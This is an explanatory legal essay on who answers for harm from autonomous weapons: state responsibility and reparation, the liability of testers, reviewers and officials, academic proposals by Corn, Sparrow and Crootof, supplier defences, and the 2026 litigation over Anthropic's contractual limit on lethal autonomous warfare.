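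CENTCOM ruled out a war crime because the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Doctors Without Borders objected that intention is not the test for a grave breach. The objection is partly right under the ICTY's standard, because an attacker who recklessly fires on a protected building might be guilty without intending to hit a hospital. But an honest mistake, even a careless one, would not be enough. CENTCOM's summary establishes that nobody knew the building was a hospital, but not whether anyone realised it might be the wrong building and fired anyway.

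The Kunduz case suggests that an American captain whose munition hit a bus by mistake would be more likely to receive a reprimand than a prison sentence. But a captain who had read the weapon's certified limit and ignored it would be in a worse position than the gunship's crew, who could not easily consult the no-strike list. If the army had never given the captain the limit, the captain's position would be much closer to the crew's, and an inquiry would have to look at the people who were supposed to pass the limit on.

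## Responsibility of states, reviewers and suppliers

If a court-martial convicts the captain of breaking a brigade order not to launch after sunset, the conviction gives nothing to the families of the 20 people who died on the bus. It also does not punish the people who tested, approved and issued the munition. The families' best legal claim is against the captain's state, and it does not depend on anyone's guilt.

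### Why the state answers for a captain who disobeyed

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires it to pay compensation, "if the case demands", when it violates the Protocol or the Geneva Conventions (ICRC, *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (Article 91)*). Kalshoven's *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces* (1991) traces the rule back to Hague Convention IV of 1907. The United States is a party to that convention, so the rule binds it even though it is not a party to the Protocol.

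The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on when a state is responsible for a wrongful act in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under Article 7, the conduct of officials acting in an official capacity is the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or contravene their instructions. The Commission's commentary, excerpted in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, cites Article 91 as confirming this rule. The captain was on duty and using an army munition, so the launch is the state's act whatever the brigade had ordered. Without this rule, a government could escape liability by writing strict limits and never enforcing them.

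Article 91 may go further because it covers "all acts" without mentioning official capacity. According to *State responsibility for violations of international humanitarian law*, the general rules apply to the law of war except where that law has its own special rules, and Article 91 looks like one. If a soldier stole a munition to settle a private feud, the state might be responsible under Article 91 even though Article 7 would treat the act as private.

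The launch must also have broken international law. If the captain exceeded the wind limit and endangered only the crew, the state has a disciplinary problem but owes nothing to the enemy. The same is true if the captain exceeded the traffic limit because using the howitzers instead would have killed more people, provided the attack was otherwise lawful. The manual is still useful to a claimant because its written warning about dusk shows that the state knew of the danger.

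A state can be in breach even if each person involved has a good defence. If brigade headquarters wrongly cleared the munition for dusk, the captain's mistake was reasonable, but headquarters is part of the same state. A claimant can argue that the state as a whole did not take feasible precautions, without proving which officer was careless.

### What reparation requires and why claims are rare

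Under the Commission's Articles, a responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm. It must restore the earlier situation where it can, pay for losses that can be valued in money, and otherwise offer satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement or an apology. For the bus, this would mean paying the survivors' medical costs and the families' lost income, and admitting the breach. If dusk launches had become regular, the state would also have to suspend them until it had evidence that the munition worked at dusk.

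Victims' families rarely reach the point of claiming compensation from a state. The ICRC explains that IHL has traditionally given individual victims no right to compensation. The claim belongs to their government, which may give it up in a peace settlement. Human rights law increasingly requires states to compensate victims directly, but courts disagree about how far it applies to fighting abroad. The ICRC adds that other parties to the Geneva Conventions may also invoke a state's responsibility, though governments seldom sue over harm to another country's citizens.

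A government with a claim also needs a court, and no court has automatic jurisdiction over every war. The commission that ruled on the Mekele air raid existed only because Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to it when they made peace. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda at the International Court of Justice in 1999 and won in 2005, but the judges did not set the compensation until 2022, when they awarded 325 million dollars of the more than 11 billion it had asked for.

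Victims' families who bring their own lawsuits usually fail. Foreign states are generally immune from suits over acts of their armed forces, and the law that allows suits against the US government excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of some passengers sued the United States and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, Koohi v. United States, in 1992. Iran had brought its own claim at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

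Armies sometimes pay victims voluntarily. After the strike on the hospital in Kunduz, American forces offered about 6,000 dollars for each person killed and 3,000 for each person injured. Such payments reach families faster than a lawsuit would, but they are small and are made without any finding of what went wrong.

An autonomous weapon makes a claim harder to prove, because the army holds the test reports, the software and any recordings. A claimant may not even know, for example, that the weapon was approved only for daytime use.

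### The reviewer, the tester, the trainer and the official

The state is responsible for the actions of the people who prepared the weapon as well as the captain's, but their personal liability is much narrower. The table gives the likely legal position in the United States if each of them made a mistake that contributed to the strike on the bus.

| Person | What they did | Likely personal consequence |
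|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Approved launches over 200 vehicles when the evidence supported 40 | Usually none for an honest misjudgement; discipline for neglect |
| Tester | Did not test at dusk | None if the report stated the gap; possible prosecution if the tester knowingly concealed it |
| Trainer | Left the traffic limit out of the course | Dereliction, if a soldier neglected a duty to teach it |
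| Fielding official | Issued the munition without the required training or tests | Administrative action, or a court-martial if the official is in uniform |

Hardly any of the people who test and review autonomous weapons are liable under international criminal law. Helping with a war crime can make someone guilty of it, but only if a war crime occurred, and a commander who relied on a bad manual has not committed one. Even if the commander had, the Rome Statute generally requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a careless tester has no such purpose. Victims usually cannot sue these people either. When someone sues a federal employee over acts done on the job, American law substitutes the government as defendant, and the exclusions for combat and foreign claims then apply.

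Later decisions depend on what the tester writes down. If the test report reads "not tested at dusk", officials have to decide whether to allow dusk launches, but neither they nor the captain have a decision to make about dusk if it reads "tested in all light conditions".

### Corn's case for procurement responsibility

Corn (2016) argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that criminal responsibility should move up to the person who approves the weapon. Corn reasons that command responsibility exists to make commanders train and supervise their soldiers properly, by threatening to punish them for crimes they should have foreseen. With an autonomous weapon, most of that preparation happens during development, before the field commander receives the weapon. The official who approves it is therefore more like a soldier's commander than the officer who launches it is.

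Under this "procurement responsibility", the official who approved a weapon would answer for "objectively foreseeable" failures of its review and testing. The official would be responsible if the fielded weapon caused a violation and the process had been objectively insufficient to prevent it. Corn wants the decision-maker to bear this burden, rather than technicians or legal advisers, so that officials have a personal reason to be cautious. He concedes that present doctrine does not support this, because procurement officials rarely command anyone.

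The proposal works in the case of a false test report. Suppose again that eight of the munition's ten mistaken attacks in the tests were on the 40 tractors. One tester deletes the tractor flights, so the report shows two mistaken attacks on 960 vehicles, or about 0.2% instead of 1%. The officials accept the same level of danger as they would have before, so they set the traffic limit at 190 vehicles instead of 40.

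The captain then launches the munition by day at ten tanks with 190 civilian vehicles nearby, 40 of them tractors. At the reported rate, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle before a tank is about 4%, but the real chance is about 45%. The munition destroys a tractor and kills the refugees on its trailer.

The captain stayed inside the approved conditions and had no reason to doubt them. The official's responsibility under Corn's test depends on whether the deletion was visible. If the test plan listed 1,000 vehicles and the report covered 960, a careful official would have asked about the missing 40, and the failure was foreseeable. If the tester had also altered the plan, the official could not reasonably have known and would not be responsible under Corn's test.

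In that second version, procurement responsibility does not reach the person most to blame, because it applies to the official and not to technicians. Ordinary law does better. Knowingly falsifying an official report is a crime under American law for soldiers and civilians alike, though the punishment would be for the lie and not for the deaths.

The word "violation" raises a further problem. The captain took proper care and made an honest mistake, so the strike on the tractor may not have violated the law of war. Corn's official would then have no violation to answer for. Command responsibility fails for the same reason when the subordinate is innocent. A legislature could avoid this problem by punishing officials for recklessly approving a dangerous weapon, whether or not anyone else broke the law.

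Corn's premise also only partly fits the munition. He was writing about machines that would replace a soldier's judgement, over which a field commander has "virtually no" influence. The captain cannot change how the software recognises tanks, but does choose when, where and in what traffic to use the munition. Corn himself allows for this when he expects the review to tell commanders where they may and may not use a system. It makes sense to hold the official responsible for setting the limits and the captain for keeping to them, rather than to move responsibility from one to the other.

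The threat of prosecution could also make officials too cautious. An official who fears a trial might approve the munition for five vehicles instead of 40, and captains would then use howitzers on roads where the munition would have killed fewer people.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if its later choices went beyond what they could predict. The commander is not to blame because the order to launch the machine does not determine its choices, and blaming the machine makes no sense because punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using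 such weapons would be unethical.

The argument is strongest for a machine that learns and sets its own course. The hypothetical munition does neither, and its operating envelope provides much of the basis for assigning responsibility that Sparrow thought was missing. Testers vouch for an error rate in stated conditions. Officials accept a certain danger to civilians when they set the limit at 40, and the captain decides whether the road meets it. If the munition hits a bus, an inquiry can compare the launch with the limits and the limits with the tests to find whose decision allowed the danger. Sparrow's point about warnings supports this reply, because he holds that responsibility passes to those who use the weapon despite a disclosed risk.

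Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse than it seems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues from negligence law that an injurer need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not how it came about. Anyone who deploys a system known to behave unpredictably has therefore foreseen the risk. The paper discusses AI agents in general, which it defines to include autonomous weapons. This reasoning works for civil claims, but general awareness that AI makes mistakes would not prove a war crime.

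The certified envelope does not help assign blame for hitting a civilian vehicle when everyone has done their job. About 4% of launches at ten tanks among 40 civilian vehicles would hit a civilian vehicle, so an army that launched 500 munitions in such conditions should expect about 20 of these strikes. The officials who chose to accept that risk are responsible for the policy, but no one is to blame for hitting a particular car, and the state may not have broken any rule.

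Individual responsibility can also disappear through a series of small lapses. Suppose the test report mentions "limited data on farm vehicles", the reviewer shortens this to "performs well in rural areas", the trainer runs out of time and the captain is in a hurry. Each lapse may be too slight to punish, but the state can still be held responsible for them together.

Officials could also use the envelope to shift blame onto commanders. If they approved the munition only for dry days with no farm vehicles and no more than five cars, nearly every real launch would fall outside the limits and every accident would look like the captain's fault. An inquiry would need to ask whether the army had issued the munition to units that could not realistically stay within those limits.

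In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that a state that uses autonomous weapons should pay for the serious violations they cause, without proof of fault and even if nobody acted wilfully. She reasons that the weapons are useful but inherently unpredictable, and compares them to the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which led courts to develop modern accident law. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects is a precedent, since it makes the launching state liable without fault for harm on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars in 1981 after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over northern Canada.

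This is better for the family in the car than a search for someone to punish, and it would give the army a financial reason to lower the error rate. But Crootof's 2016 proposal covers serious violations of IHL, and the 20 strikes in the example may not be violations. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would have another problem. A state would pay for every car the munition hit but only for unlawful harm from howitzers, so it might prefer howitzers. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war, which would solve both problems. This would also cost states far more, and they are unlikely to accept it soon.

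Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents if those who deploy them cannot practically manage or insure the risk. That concern is less serious for a state, which can pay from its own budget and already controls where its forces use the weapon.

### Suppliers

The munition's manufacturer has considerable protection in American courts. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the family of a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued its manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Cases like Koohi, in which the makers of Aegis escaped liability because the harm arose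 from combat, are a further obstacle for bystanders.

The last Boyle condition gives a supplier a reason to be frank. If a company told the army about the attacks on tractors, it would be well placed to use the defence, and the government would be responsible for what happened next. If it deleted the tractor flights instead, it would lose the defence and might face prosecution for fraud.

A supplier may also try to limit use by contract. The contract binds the government department that signed it, and if the department breaks it, the company may be entitled to claim damages or end the contract. The captain is not a party to the contract and would be bound by the limit only if the army made it an order.

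The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, concerned a contractual limit on autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed activities such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce the terms technically or directly see how the military used the model.

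Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit resembled that for an operating envelope. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that, judging by its training and testing, Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, including the weapons limit. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic refused the clause two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

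Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it could not switch the model off remotely, but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

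On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

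The Pentagon reasonably objects to a supplier's veto. A company cannot see the road or compare the munition with the howitzers, and soldiers need to know that their software will still work tomorrow. But the company may know better than anyone where its model fails, and it can warn of those failures without claiming a right to forbid the use. The majority's reasoning seems to leave room for such warnings, since the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Judge Henderson feared that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label, and a supplier in that position might also soften its warnings.

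Neither ruling decides what a commander may do with an autonomous weapon. Even if a supplier's limit is removed from a contract, the government still knows what the supplier told it. If the Pentagon put the version of Claude that Amodei described into the captain's munition without new tests that answered his warning, the official who approved it could hardly claim that a mistaken attack on a bus was unforeseeable.
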